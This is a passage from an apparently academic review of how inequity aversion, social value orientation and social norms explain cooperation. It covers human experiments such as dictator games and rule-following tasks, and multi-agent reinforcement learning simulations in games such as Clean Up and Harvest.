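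That guarantee applies to any set of norms, including bad ones. Suppose that two drivers earn 2 points each if both drive on the left, because the roads suit it better, and 1 point each if both drive on the right. If everybody expects everybody else to drive on the right, a driver who switches alone earns 0 instead of 1. Each driver would need to expect at least a third of the others to switch too. A group can therefore keep a norm that every member would prefer to replace, and simulated groups sometimes settle on a poor convention in the same way. Sanctions can make this worse. In the Stag Hunt above, a norm that penalizes hunting by more than 1 point makes foraging dominant, so agents earn 2 points each instead of 5. The same penalty would have made hunting dominant if the norm had required it.

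Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept that many norms that arise as equilibria may be Pareto suboptimal, meaning that another arrangement would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. They suggest that people criticise such norms by imagining how much better off everyone could be. But they see these judgements as only one influence on behaviour, and people must still consider what others will do.

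Peysakhovich and Lerer's result does not apply here, even though one convention now has a higher total payoff than the other. Their proof assumes that an agent choosing the safe option earns at least as much when its partner takes the risky one as when its partner also plays safe, but here a mismatch gives both drivers nothing. Both drivers earn the same in every cell, so giving weight to the other's payoff again multiplies every payoff by the same factor. A prosocial driver therefore needs the same belief as a selfish one before it will move to the left. Concern for others' payoffs helps with coordination when a failure hurts one agent more than the other, as when one hunter faces the stag alone.

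## Human experiments: concern for outcomes or respect for norms

Inequity aversion and norm compliance both began as descriptions of people. They are hard to tell apart in a laboratory, because a person who dislikes inequality and a person who obeys a rule of fair sharing often do the same thing. In the dictator game, for example, an experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, $10, and the dictator may pass any part of it to an anonymous recipient, who has no say. A dictator who gives $5 could be acting from either motive.

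Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, each dollar a dictator gives lowers their payoff by 1 point and their lead by 2, so giving raises utility whenever the guilt weight $\beta$ is above 1/2. When dividing $10, a dictator with $\beta = 0.6$ gets a utility of 4 from keeping everything and 5 from splitting equally. A dictator who feels no guilt but loses more than 5 points for breaking a rule of equal splitting also gives $5. The gift is consistent with both motives, and watching more people play the same game does not distinguish them. To solve this problem, which economists call an identification problem, an experimenter has to change something that matters under only one of the two explanations.

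### Giving and taking

Outcome-based motives depend only on final payoffs, so experiments can separate them from norms by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing the actions that lead to them. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), did this with two versions of the dictator game. In the giving version, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing. In the version they call the "bully" game, each starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both versions offer the same eleven final splits. A dictator who is inequity-averse or has a social value orientation should choose the same split in both, however strong that motive is. But a norm can apply differently to taking $3 and giving $2, even though both leave the recipient with $2.

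Explaining behaviour by a norm is circular unless the experimenter measures the norm separately from the behaviour. Krupka and Weber measured it with a coordination game. They asked 199 participants, none of whom played the dictator game, to read a description of one version of it and rate each of the eleven choices on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end, they drew one choice at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to every rater whose rating of it was the most common in the session. Raters therefore did best by predicting what others would regard as appropriate, even if they disagreed with it. Bicchieri's definition of a norm also depends on what people expect others to regard as appropriate.

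The table gives the average ratings for the splits that favour the dictator and for the equal split, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Final split (dictator, recipient) | Giving version | Taking version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Raters of both versions rated the equal split highest and keeping everything lowest. They judged the splits in between more harshly when the dictator had to take money to reach them.

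Krupka and Weber then assume that a dictator's utility is

$$U(a) = m\,\pi(a) + n\,N(a)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the money the dictator ends up with after action $a$, $N(a)$ is the rating of that action, and $m$ and $n$ are the weights on money and on appropriateness. The ratio $n/m$ is the number of dollars that one rating point is worth to the dictator. Their estimate, from the choices described below, comes to about $2.83.

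Given this value, the two versions should lead to different choices. A dictator who keeps all $10 instead of splitting equally gains $5. In the giving version, this lowers the rating by 1.67 points, worth $4.73, so keeping everything is slightly better. In the taking version, it lowers the rating by 1.83 points, worth $5.18, so the equal split is slightly better. Keeping $6 or $7 is worse than either in both versions, and by a wider margin in the taking version. The ratings therefore predict more equal splits in the taking version and, among dictators who don't split equally, a larger share who keep everything.

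A separate group of students at Carnegie Mellon University then played privately for real money, with 52 dictators in the giving version and 54 in the taking version. Leaving aside the nine who gave away more than half, 17% split equally in the giving version and 37% in the taking version. Of those who left the recipient less than $5, 40% left nothing in the giving version and 52% in the taking version. Recipients ended up with an average of $2.46 in the giving version and $3.11 in the taking version.

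A motive that depends only on final payoffs cannot produce these differences. However, the sample was small and consisted mostly of male students from science and mathematics classes. The ratings also predicted only the direction of the two shifts, because the researchers estimated the weights from the same choices the weights were meant to explain.

Neither formula explains small gifts well. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a dictator who values each dollar equally does best by giving either nothing or half. The ratings lead to the same result, because approval rises most steeply at the last step, from $4 to $5. Yet 46% of dictators in the giving version gave between $1 and $4. Krupka and Weber account for these gifts by assuming that choices are partly random.

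Outside raters also seem to have the same norm in mind as the people playing the game. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties, and found that the rater's role made no difference to the ratings.

### Adding an option to the game

A new option should not affect someone with fixed preferences over payoffs unless they choose it. They should also have no reason to choose it if it only leads to a split they have already turned down.

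Lazear, Malmendier and Weber tested in 2012 whether dictators share out of concern for outcomes by letting them decline to play. A dictator who declined kept $10, and the recipient got nothing and never learned of the game. The payoffs were the same as from playing and keeping everything, but most dictators declined, and average sharing fell by about half. Krupka and Weber's raters gave declining an average rating of −0.07 for social appropriateness, against −0.82 for playing and keeping the $10. Compared with an equal split, declining earns the dictator $5 more and lowers the rating by less than one point, worth about $2.70.

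The option to decline also changed what the recipient knew. A dictator might decline in order to avoid disappointing the recipient or looking selfish, without thinking about any norm. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a purely payoff-based explanation than for a norm-based one.

In 2007 and 2008, John List and Nicholas Bardsley published dictator game experiments that added an option to take money from the recipient. The option changed what dictators did, even though taking could only produce less equal payoffs than those already available. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the option should matter only to people who gave nothing before, since they might now take. Someone with $\beta$ above 1/2 should give as much as before.

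Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's calculation of appropriateness explains why a new option might change what counts as fair. They rate each outcome against all the others, so adding one changes the ratings of the rest. When two people divide a fixed total, the most appropriate outcome is the middle one. Suppose a dictator has $20, the recipient has $10, and the dictator can give any whole number of dollars up to 10. The middle option is to give $5, which leaves both with $15. If the dictator can also take up to $10, the middle option is to give nothing. Someone who gives $5 in the first game and nothing in the second may be following the same norm in both.

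Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's basic theory does not explain the difference between giving and taking, because both versions have the same set of payoffs. To handle such cases, they give more weight to losses of money that a person already has a claim to. In the taking version, the recipient has a claim to the first $5.

If people care about appropriateness, they should give it similar weight in different experiments, even when the norms differ. Krupka and Weber estimated how much money people would give up to take a very appropriate action instead of a very inappropriate one. The estimate was $5.66 in their own experiment, $5.68 in the experiment where dictators could decline, and $2.67 in List's data, though the last is imprecise (standard error about $1) because there were only 70 participants. Pooling all 359 participants gave $4.95, and the weights did not differ statistically significantly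 between experiments. Krupka and Weber conclude that people will give up roughly $5, which fits the first two data sets well and List's less clearly.

### Following a rule that affects nobody else

An experimenter can also use a task with only one participant, so that there are no other people's payoffs to care about. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports four sets of experiments with about 14,000 participants, using a simplified version of a task that Kimbrough and Vostroknutov published in 2016.

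Participants move a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. They start with 20 units of money, worth $1 in total, and lose one unit every second. The light turns green after 12 seconds. The instructions state that the rule is to wait for the green light, but also that participants earn most by moving as fast as possible. Participants face no penalty for going through the red light, and doing so does not affect anyone else.

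Of the 4,970 participants who went straight into the task, 70% waited. Another 2,762 first had to answer questions about how waiting would affect their earnings, and 58% of them waited. Some of the waiting in the larger group probably came from inattention, but most people waited even after working out the cost. Following the rule cost them about 48% of what they could have earned. When the researchers replaced the traffic light with an abstract symbol, 60% of 1,251 participants still waited, so the familiar image of a red light does not explain the waiting. In the original 2016 study, run in a university laboratory, 62.5% of participants waited.

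Another experiment measured how much the decision to wait depended on what other people think. Gächter and colleagues asked 158 participants whether they would wait if 0–20% of people disapproved of breaking the rule, if 21–40% did, and so on. The share who would wait rose from 35% at the lowest level of disapproval to 56% at the highest. Of the participants, 19% would wait at every level, 29% would never wait, and 30% would start waiting once disapproval passed some threshold. The other 22% showed no consistent pattern. Another 159 participants were asked whether they would wait given different shares of people following the rule, and the results were similar.

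People who always wait behave like an agent whose norm cost is a high fixed penalty. People with a threshold behave like an agent whose penalty is $kq$, which grows with the share of the group it expects to approve. People who never wait behave as if $k$ were too small to matter. A model with a single type of norm follower would not fit all of these groups.

Participants also responded to what they saw others do. In a third experiment, with more than 7,000 people, the screen showed one to six other circles that replayed the movements of earlier participants. In groups of two or more, one rule-breaker lowered the share who waited by about 8 percentage points. When all six broke the rule, 55% still waited, compared with 77% of people who saw no others. Watching others follow the rule made no significant difference. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and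 colleagues, 2025) also found that seeing violations leads to more violations.

The fourth experiment added another party's payoff to the same task. Of 501 participants under the original conditions, 55% waited. For another 507, the experimenters set aside $1 for the Red Cross and cancelled the donation if the participant broke the rule. In this group, 61% waited. Adding a 10% chance of losing all earnings for breaking the rule made almost no difference (62%), while a 90% chance raised the share to 78%.

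The donation allows a rough comparison of the two motives. Waiting cost a participant around 50 to 60 cents and saved the Red Cross $1. An agent with a linear SVO angle above about 31° would therefore wait when a donation was at stake and go through the light when it was not. With the rule alone, 55% of participants waited, and the donation raised that share by only about 7 percentage points. However, the donation could not change the behavior of people who would have waited anyway, and some of them may also care about the Red Cross. Each participant was in only one condition, so we cannot tell from the experiment how often the two motives occur in the same person.

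The experimenter set the rule, so some participants may have waited because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Gächter and colleagues accept this but argue that a rule is by nature a demand for certain behaviour, so they were measuring the response to such a demand. Their defence is reasonable for rules issued by an authority but weaker for unannounced norms, which people have to work out from what others do.

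Some evidence suggests that rule-following in these tasks is related to behaviour towards other people. Gächter and colleagues report that rule-followers are more likely to be conditional cooperators, people who cooperate in a social dilemma if others do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2016) found that people who followed rules more also demanded larger offers. They take this to mean that people reject low offers because they think norm-breakers should be punished.

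### The case for distributional preferences

The ultimatum game was one of the main reasons for proposing inequity aversion in the first place. Suppose the proposer offers $s$ dollars out of 10. Accepting gives the responder a utility of $s - \alpha(10 - 2s)$, and rejecting gives 0, so the responder rejects offers below

$$\frac{10\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}.$$

A responder with an envy weight $\alpha$ of 0.5 rejects any offer below $2.50. The threshold rises to $3.33 at $\alpha = 1$ and $4.44 at $\alpha = 4$. The value of $\alpha$ also determines whether an exploited cooperator in a public goods game will pay to punish a free rider, so a researcher can estimate it in one game and use it to predict behavior in another.

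Norm-based explanations have more difficulty doing this. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov acknowledge the criticism that such models give researchers too much freedom, since some norm can be found to fit almost any behaviour. Measuring the norm first, as Krupka and Weber do, removes some of this freedom, but researchers have to measure it again for each new situation. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov therefore calculate the norm from the payoffs. The equal split was always the most appropriate action in Krupka and Weber's experiments, so the norm raters agreed on was partly about how payoffs are divided.

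Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2024), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning*, cite research showing that children develop an aversion to being behind (envy) much earlier than an aversion to being ahead (guilt). The published version, *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, gives the ages as about 4 and 8. Researchers have also reported aversion to inequity in other primates and in dogs. These findings make it hard to argue that envy is only a local custom. Guilt is more plausibly learned, and many adults show little of it.

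Stable individual differences don't favour either explanation. They fit a distributional motive, because the formulas treat the weights as lasting traits, but rule-following is stable too. In Krupka and Weber's experiment, 16 of 52 dictators kept everything in the giving version, and 16 of 54 did so in the taking version. Roughly three in ten people therefore seem to be selfish in both versions, although different people played each one. Gächter and colleagues cite a study that gave the same people a rule-following task twice, a month apart. About 61% followed the rule the first time and 62% the second, and individuals' tendencies were stable.

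The greater difficulty for the distributional account is that the estimated weights may depend on which options the experimenter offered. Suppose a dictator chooses between a split of $10 for themselves and $2 for the recipient, and a split of $5 each. In Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's theory, the first split is the norm, because the option with the larger total payoff is always the norm when there are only two. If a third option gives the dictator $2 and the recipient $10, total dissatisfaction is 11 for each unequal split and 10 for the equal one, so the equal split becomes the norm.

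A person who follows the norm in both cases switches from $10 and $2 to $5 each. A researcher who fits the Fehr–Schmidt formula would conclude from the first choice that $\beta$ is below 0.625 and from the second that it is above 0.625, even though no inequity-averse person would choose the third option. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov suggest that this may help explain why people appear to care about equality in some experiments and about the total payoff in others.

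### Learning inequity aversion from another person

If people can acquire inequity aversion from one another, it is harder to distinguish a distributional preference from a norm. Zhang and colleagues tested whether people can acquire aversion to advantageous inequity, the guilt term in the formula. They chose this form because people rarely give up money to avoid being ahead. They used a version of the ultimatum game in which the responder sometimes gets the larger share.

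In the first experiment, 200 people in the United States responded to offers of about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 cents out of a dollar and rated how fair many of the offers were. They believed that each offer came from a different person, but the researchers had set the offers in advance. Next, participants made 100 decisions of the same kind, 20 for each type of offer, on behalf of another responder, called the Teacher. These decisions did not affect their own earnings. After each one, they learned whether the Teacher would have preferred to accept or reject. One Teacher tended to reject only offers that gave the Teacher less than the proposer, while the other tended to reject unequal offers in either direction. Participants then went back to making decisions for themselves.

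Among the 100 people whose Teacher rejected inequality in both directions, the rate at which they rejected offers for themselves rose by about 9 percentage points for 70-cent offers and about 12 points for 90-cent offers, even though rejecting meant giving up their own money. They also rated these offers as less fair than before. People with the other Teacher did not significantly change how often they rejected these offers, and they rated them as slightly fairer than before. Neither group rejected equal offers more often, so the first group had not become more inclined to reject everything.

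The second experiment (97 people per group in the analysis) left out the Teacher's feedback on the most unequal offers. Participants whose Teacher rejected inequality in both directions saw these rejections only for offers of about 70 cents. They still became more likely to reject 90-cent offers for themselves, and the increase was about 12 points larger than in the other group. They had apparently learned a general attitude to being ahead, not just a response to each size of offer.

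The researchers also compared seven models of how participants learned. The best one assumed that participants estimate the Teacher's envy and guilt weights, as in the Fehr–Schmidt formula, and update these estimates after each round of feedback. It did better than simple reinforcement learning, in which a participant learns separately how good it is to accept or reject each type of offer. People may therefore understand another person's standard of fairness as a pair of weights on inequality, even when they learn it from approval and disapproval.

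eLife, which published the work, rated the evidence for its main claims as "incomplete". Its editors and reviewers were concerned that participants might not have learned egalitarianism, and that those with the more selfish Teacher might instead have become less guilty. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* acknowledges that there was no neutral condition, in which the Teacher had no clear preference or gave no feedback. An earlier study by the group included an indifferent Teacher and found little spontaneous change, but it looked at aversion to being behind. Within each group, rejections rose with one Teacher and stayed about the same with the other, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the fairness ratings moved in both directions, so the selfish Teacher did have some influence.

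It is also unclear whether participants came to dislike being ahead or only applied the Teacher's standard. The Fehr–Schmidt formula suggests they only applied the standard. Accepting 90 cents when the proposer gets 10 gives a utility of $90 - 80\beta$, so someone maximizing utility would reject the offer only if $\beta$ were above 1.125. For an offer of 70 cents, $\beta$ would have to be above 1.75. Both values exceed Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1. Someone who rejects these offers because they think people should refuse unfair advantages would not need such an extreme dislike of inequality.

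Researchers could separate the two explanations by using Krupka and Weber's method to have participants rate how appropriate others consider each choice, both before and after learning. If the ratings changed as much as the choices, participants probably learned a norm. If participants rejected more offers but their ratings stayed the same, a change in preference is more likely.

### From people to artificial agents

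Designers often use human data to set the weights in an agent's reward. These experiments suggest that an inequity weight estimated in one game may not describe the same people in another, because changing the options or the starting amounts can change how they behave. The weight people give to appropriateness seems to vary less, as long as researchers measure the norm for each situation. An agent built on this model would keep a fixed weight on appropriateness and learn from its group how appropriate each action is. In the rule-following experiments, many people also adjusted to how widely others shared the norm, while some followed it regardless.

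A designer could use the rating method to obtain norms. It does not require access to anyone's rewards, and it asks people to predict a shared judgement, which they seem to do consistently. Ratings from Pittsburgh and Michigan were almost the same, although the sessions were years apart and Krupka and Weber used different procedures. But the dictator game has a short list of possible actions. In Clean Up, whether it is wrong to stay among the apples at a given moment depends on what everyone has done so far. Somebody would have to describe the relevant behaviour before people could rate it.

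These experiments offer little direct evidence about which reward produces cooperation. Neither the dictator game nor the traffic light task is a social dilemma, and Krupka and Weber chose the dictator game partly because the dictator need not guess what an opponent will do. Game theory suggests that cooperation between inequity-averse agents depends on such guesses. The participants also already shared norms, such as equal splitting and waiting at red lights. Agents that start with random behaviour have no such norms, so the human results cannot show whether a group of them would develop any.

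Most participants were students or online workers in the United States, and most made only a few decisions. Gächter and colleagues note that other research suggests rule-following may decline when people repeatedly observe one another. Agents in reinforcement learning experiments observe each other over thousands of episodes, so such a decline would have far more time to develop.

Even an agent that matches human choices in these games may not have a human motive. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that an AI system that behaves like people need not reach its decisions as they do. An agent trained to wait at the light might have learned a fixed penalty for going through red, a belief about what others approve of, or a link between red and waiting. All three agents would wait when alone, and their behavior would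 differ from one another's only when others on the screen started to go through the light.

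## Simulations with rewards that depend on others' payoffs

Simulations can test whether concern for others' payoffs is enough for agents that start out behaving randomly to learn to cooperate. The human experiments could not test this.

Hughes and colleagues started this line of research with groups of five agents that compare running totals of reward, called traces. If they compared rewards step by step, an agent would be ahead of everyone in the step when it picked an apple and level with them a step later. The formula for a trace is

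$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $e_j^t$ is agent $j$'s trace at step $t$, $r_j^t$ is its reward at that step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The designer chooses $\lambda$ to set how fast old rewards fade. At each step, the agent receives its own reward minus the envy and guilt terms, which compare traces instead of final payoffs.

Traces change how strongly the weights affect an agent. An apple adds 1 to an agent's trace, and this addition fades over many steps. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.95, for example, the apple adds $1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots$, or 20 in total. An agent that stays ahead of all the others during that time loses about $20\beta$ for each apple it picks. With $\beta = 0.05$ it loses 1 point, as much as the apple was worth. The same weight has almost no effect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so a designer cannot take a weight from a payoff table or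 a human experiment and use it unchanged in a continuing game.

### Guilt in Clean Up, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained agents in Clean Up and in Harvest, an earlier version of Commons Harvest. Clean Up begins with so much waste in the river that no apples grow until an agent cleans it. In both games an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Agents with no social motive failed in both games.

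In Clean Up, when all five agents had guilt (aversion to being ahead), two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the collective return was high. Envy (aversion to being behind) did not help. In Harvest, guilt in all five agents helped a little, while envy helped much more, even when only one of the five had it.

Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what cooperation requires in each game. In Clean Up, an agent has to do extra work by cleaning. A guilty agent that has eaten more than the others can reduce its lead fastest by cleaning, because this grows apples for them, and it soon learns this by trial and error. An envious agent can fine free riders, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

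In Harvest, an agent cooperates by leaving apples alone. Guilt is a noisy signal there because it depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly. An agent that takes too many apples, however, can be fined while it is taking them.

A short calculation, simplified from the one Hughes and colleagues give for large groups, shows why guilt works only when many agents cooperate. Suppose that over the next few steps each cooperator earns $c$, each defector earns a larger amount $d$, and a share $s$ of the group cooperates. The group's average payoff is then $d - s(d-c)$, so a defector is ahead of it by $s(d-c)$. A defector with guilt weight $\beta$ has a utility of

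$$d - \beta s (d - c),$$

which is below $c$ when $s > 1/\beta$. If the weight is 2, counting the build-up from the trace, cooperating pays only once more than half the group already cooperates. With fewer cooperators, even a guilty agent does better to defect.

Hughes and colleagues argue that agents' early behaviour matters. In Clean Up, agents learn some cleaning early on, which guilt can then strengthen. In Harvest, they first learn to pick everything, so an envious agent has defectors to fine. This explanation fits both results, but Hughes and colleagues did not test it by changing the agents' early behaviour.

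In a mixed group, a guilty agent that cleans among selfish ones grows apples that they eat, and it can't make them do their share. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because cooperation in Clean Up required nearly every agent in the group to be guilty. A single envious agent in Harvest can change the behaviour of four selfish ones by fining them. But each fine lowers the group's total score by 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and groups with envious agents lost a large part of their harvest this way.

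### Why the timing of the reward matters

An agent that neglects the river loses apples many steps later, when it is hard to tell whether its own actions or something else caused the loss. Working out which earlier action caused a later reward is called the temporal credit assignment problem. Hughes and colleagues propose that inequity aversion works as an "early warning system". A guilty agent loses reward as soon as it pulls ahead, long before the field runs out of apples. In Harvest, an envious agent has a reason to fine others as soon as they overharvest, so they are also penalized early.

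They tested the early warning account by delaying the intrinsic reward, which removed the benefit of guilt in Clean Up and of envy in Harvest. A delay should have mattered little if inequity aversion helped only by changing how much reward agents received overall, so the result supports the account. It does not show, however, that the warning has to come from unequal payoffs. A prompt penalty for leaving the river dirty, regardless of what anyone had earned, might have the same effect.

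Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that traces also have a weakness, because they record only what agents have already earned. An agent that has spent 50 steps cleaning has a trace close to zero, so it looks badly off just before the apples its cleaning made possible start to grow.

### Groups with the same or different orientations

McKee and colleagues replaced inequity aversion with the form of social value orientation that penalises the distance between an agent's reward angle and its target. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. In some populations all the agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied, with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°.

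The games were Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. The table gives the collective return and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Clean Up: return | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
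| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents with a 45° target earned almost nothing in Clean Up. The payoff tables suggest this result, since that target doesn't penalize equal payoffs, even when they are very small.

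Populations of pure altruists, with a target of 90°, earned far more but shared it unequally. An agent reaches 90° only by earning nothing while others earn something, and a whole group cannot do this at once. Most agents learned to do the prosocial work, while a few collected the rewards. The workers kept doing this work whichever agents they met, so they had not learned to adjust to their group.

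Populations with mixed social preferences shared returns better than uniform ones. McKee and colleagues compared median returns, which are low when only a few agents earn anything. In HarvestPatch, the average median was 27.8 across mixed populations and 15.8 across uniform ones. In Clean Up, it was 14.4 and 4.2, respectively. They conclude that variety in social preferences helps.

The uniform and mixed populations differed in more than variety, which leaves room for doubt about its effect. The uniform populations had targets of 0°, 45° and 90°, while the averages of the mixed ones ran from 15° to 75°. At 45°, the only value that both kinds share, mixing made little difference to collective return, and both kinds failed in Clean Up. McKee and colleagues did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the 75° mixture may have succeeded because of its average target, its variety or both. There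 is some evidence that variety helps in HarvestPatch, where mixed populations with high averages tended to have somewhat higher median returns when their targets were more widely spread. The effect was not statistically significant in Clean Up.

They also looked at behaviour in one successful mixed population for each game. Agents with higher targets cleaned more and set off for the river while they could still see apples to pick. In HarvestPatch they more often left the last apple of a patch and stayed further from other agents, which reduced the pressure on each patch. No agent in these groups received a reward for following or enforcing a rule, though an observer might take these habits for norms.

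### Counting rewards that are still to come

Wei and colleagues apply their combined utility for altruism and fairness to future payoffs instead of past ones. Their paper went online in July 2026, but it carries the reference format of a 2022 conference, so the experiments may be several years old. For two agents, the utility is

$$U_i = \left(a R_i^{\rho} + (1-a) R_j^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the discounted rewards that the two agents go on to earn from the present step onwards. Here $a$ is the weight on the agent's own rewards, and $\rho$ is the fairness parameter. An agent that is cleaning now and will eat later no longer looks poor.

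In Clean Up, Wei and colleagues chose $a = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$ after trying a range of values. These agents give more weight to their partner's reward than to their own, but their utility also depends on equality. Suppose an agent will earn 2 and its partner 10. Moving one apple from the partner to the agent would raise the agent's utility from 6.50 to 6.63. With $\rho = 1$, which leaves only altruism, the same change would lower its utility from 7.6 to 7.2.

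The experiment used two agents and made cleaning harder than usual by having half of all cleaning attempts fail. Wei and colleagues trained each type of agent ten times and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning action at least 50 times per episode. With the combined utility, both agents became cleaners in nine of the ten runs. Inequity-averse agents modelled on those of Hughes and colleagues both became cleaners in two. In every run with selfish agents, or with agents that each received the group's average reward, only one agent became a cleaner.

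Pairs with the combined utility earned about 310 points per episode, compared with 180 for pairs rewarded with the group average, 140 for inequity-averse pairs and 120 for selfish pairs. When cleaning always worked, the combined utility led both agents to clean in only six of ten runs, though inequity aversion did so in just three.

Wei and colleagues then changed one parameter at a time in Clean Up. Agents cleaned more as they became more altruistic, with the weight on their own payoff falling from 0.9 to 0.1, but at very low weights they shared both work and rewards much less equally. Lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −0.2, which makes agents care more about fairness, made little difference to the total amount of cleaning, but the agents divided the work and the apples more evenly.

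Fairness mattered less in Harvest, where agents earned nearly equal amounts under every method, even when selfish agents emptied the field. The combined utility gave the highest return, at 720 points per episode, compared with 490 for selfish agents and 430 for inequity-averse ones. However, Wei and colleagues seem to have run each method only once in this comparison.

Two agents are also an easy case for any reward that depends on averages, because each agent's action affects all the others. The combined utility still requires every agent to know what the others earn.

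### Estimating payoffs that agents cannot see

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, try to remove that requirement. During training, each agent receives a record of what every other agent observed and did, but it sees only its own rewards. It trains a small network on its own experience to predict the reward from an observation, an action and the next observation, then applies this network to the other agents' records. For example, an agent that has learned that stepping onto an apple gives 1 point will estimate that any other agent that does so also receives 1 point.

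This works because every agent in the main experiments earns points for the same events, and each observation is centred on the agent that made it. An agent that only cleans may forget what an apple reward looks like, so Mohamed and colleagues have each agent store up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and keep training its network on them.

They use these estimates in three kinds of social preference: linear SVO, inequity aversion, and benevolence, which adds a share of the others' average payoff to the agent's own. The estimates can form part of the reward, as in the work of Hughes and colleagues, or they can change the policy update, the step in which the learning algorithm makes some actions more likely and others less so. In the second version, benevolent agents become more likely to repeat an action if the others did better than expected after it, while their own reward stays the same.

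Some versions also include a look-ahead to address the problem that cleaners look poor. Each agent already has a critic, the part of its network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. With the look-ahead, the agent applies its critic to another agent's situation and adds the scaled result to that agent's trace. A cleaner then gets credit for the apples that will soon grow.

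Mohamed and colleagues tested these agents in Clean Up with five agents, Commons Harvest with seven, and a variant of Escape Room. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Escape Room to study agents that can reward each other for help. Agents can stand at a door or pull a lever. Each agent that pulls loses 1 point, and if at least half the group pulls in the same step, everyone at the door earns 10. With five agents, the best result is two at the door and three at the lever, for a total of 17. The researchers chose each agent's settings on three random seeds (training runs that differ only in their random numbers), then trained it from scratch on eight new seeds and reported only the results from the new seeds.

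Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. The best agents that used estimates of others' payoffs reached the full 17 points, the same as agents that saw the true payoffs. After an agent has walked through the open door itself, it can use the reward it received to estimate what another agent gets for doing the same.

### More apples or fairer shares

The Clean Up results show a trade-off between output and fairness. Mohamed and colleagues measure fairness with Nash welfare, which is close to the geometric mean of the agents' returns. If five agents earn 306 each, Nash welfare is 306. If four of them split the same total of 1,530 equally and the fifth earns nothing, it falls to about 116.

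| Reward in Clean Up | Others' payoffs | Collective return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No social motive | not used | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Benevolence, in the reward | true | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Benevolence, in the reward | estimated | 1,512 | 85 | 0 |
| Benevolence, in the policy update | estimated | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion | true | 964 | 178 | 96 |
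| Inequity aversion with look-ahead | estimated | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

The benevolent agents that saw true payoffs picked about 1,530 apples, but the poorest of them earned nothing. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. A benevolent agent's reward depends on the total number of apples, not on who gets them, so this inequality does not lower it. Among McKee and colleagues' uniform altruists, a few agents also took most of the rewards.

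The inequity-averse agents with estimated payoffs and a look-ahead picked about 12% fewer apples than the benevolent group, and their Nash welfare was 270. Each agent ate about a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal division. The difference in output may be due to chance, since the 95% intervals overlap (±289 for the benevolent group and ±93 for the inequity-averse group), but the difference in fairness is far too large to be.

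These two groups differ in both their preference and their source of payoffs, so the result does not show that using estimated payoffs is fairer than using true ones. When benevolent agents used estimates in the reward, the poorest agent again earned nothing, so the preference seems to matter more than the source of payoffs.

Inequity-averse agents collected 1,353 apples when they used estimated payoffs and 964 when they used true ones. But only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead in this comparison, and adding it roughly doubled their return, so it may explain the whole gain. Mohamed and colleagues say they did not test their explanations directly.

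They also ran Clean Up with two of the five agents valuing each apple at 2 points instead of 1. An agent that estimates the others' payoffs then misjudges some of them, because it assumes that they value apples as it does. The poorest agent still did better with estimates than with true payoffs (224 points against 117 under inequity aversion). The agents that valued apples more did not get more of them in any version, so the misjudgement did little harm. Mohamed and colleagues note that the test would have been harder if agents with true payoffs had acted on the difference in value.

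This method solves only part of the visibility problem. It needs each agent's full record of observations and actions during training, and a company that keeps its agents' rewards private may refuse to share those records too. The method also assumes that agents earn rewards for the same kinds of events. An agent that collects apples may be able to estimate the reward another agent gets for an apple, but a delivery robot has no experience it could use to estimate the reward a hospital robot gets for reaching a ward on time.

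### Levelling down and giving up

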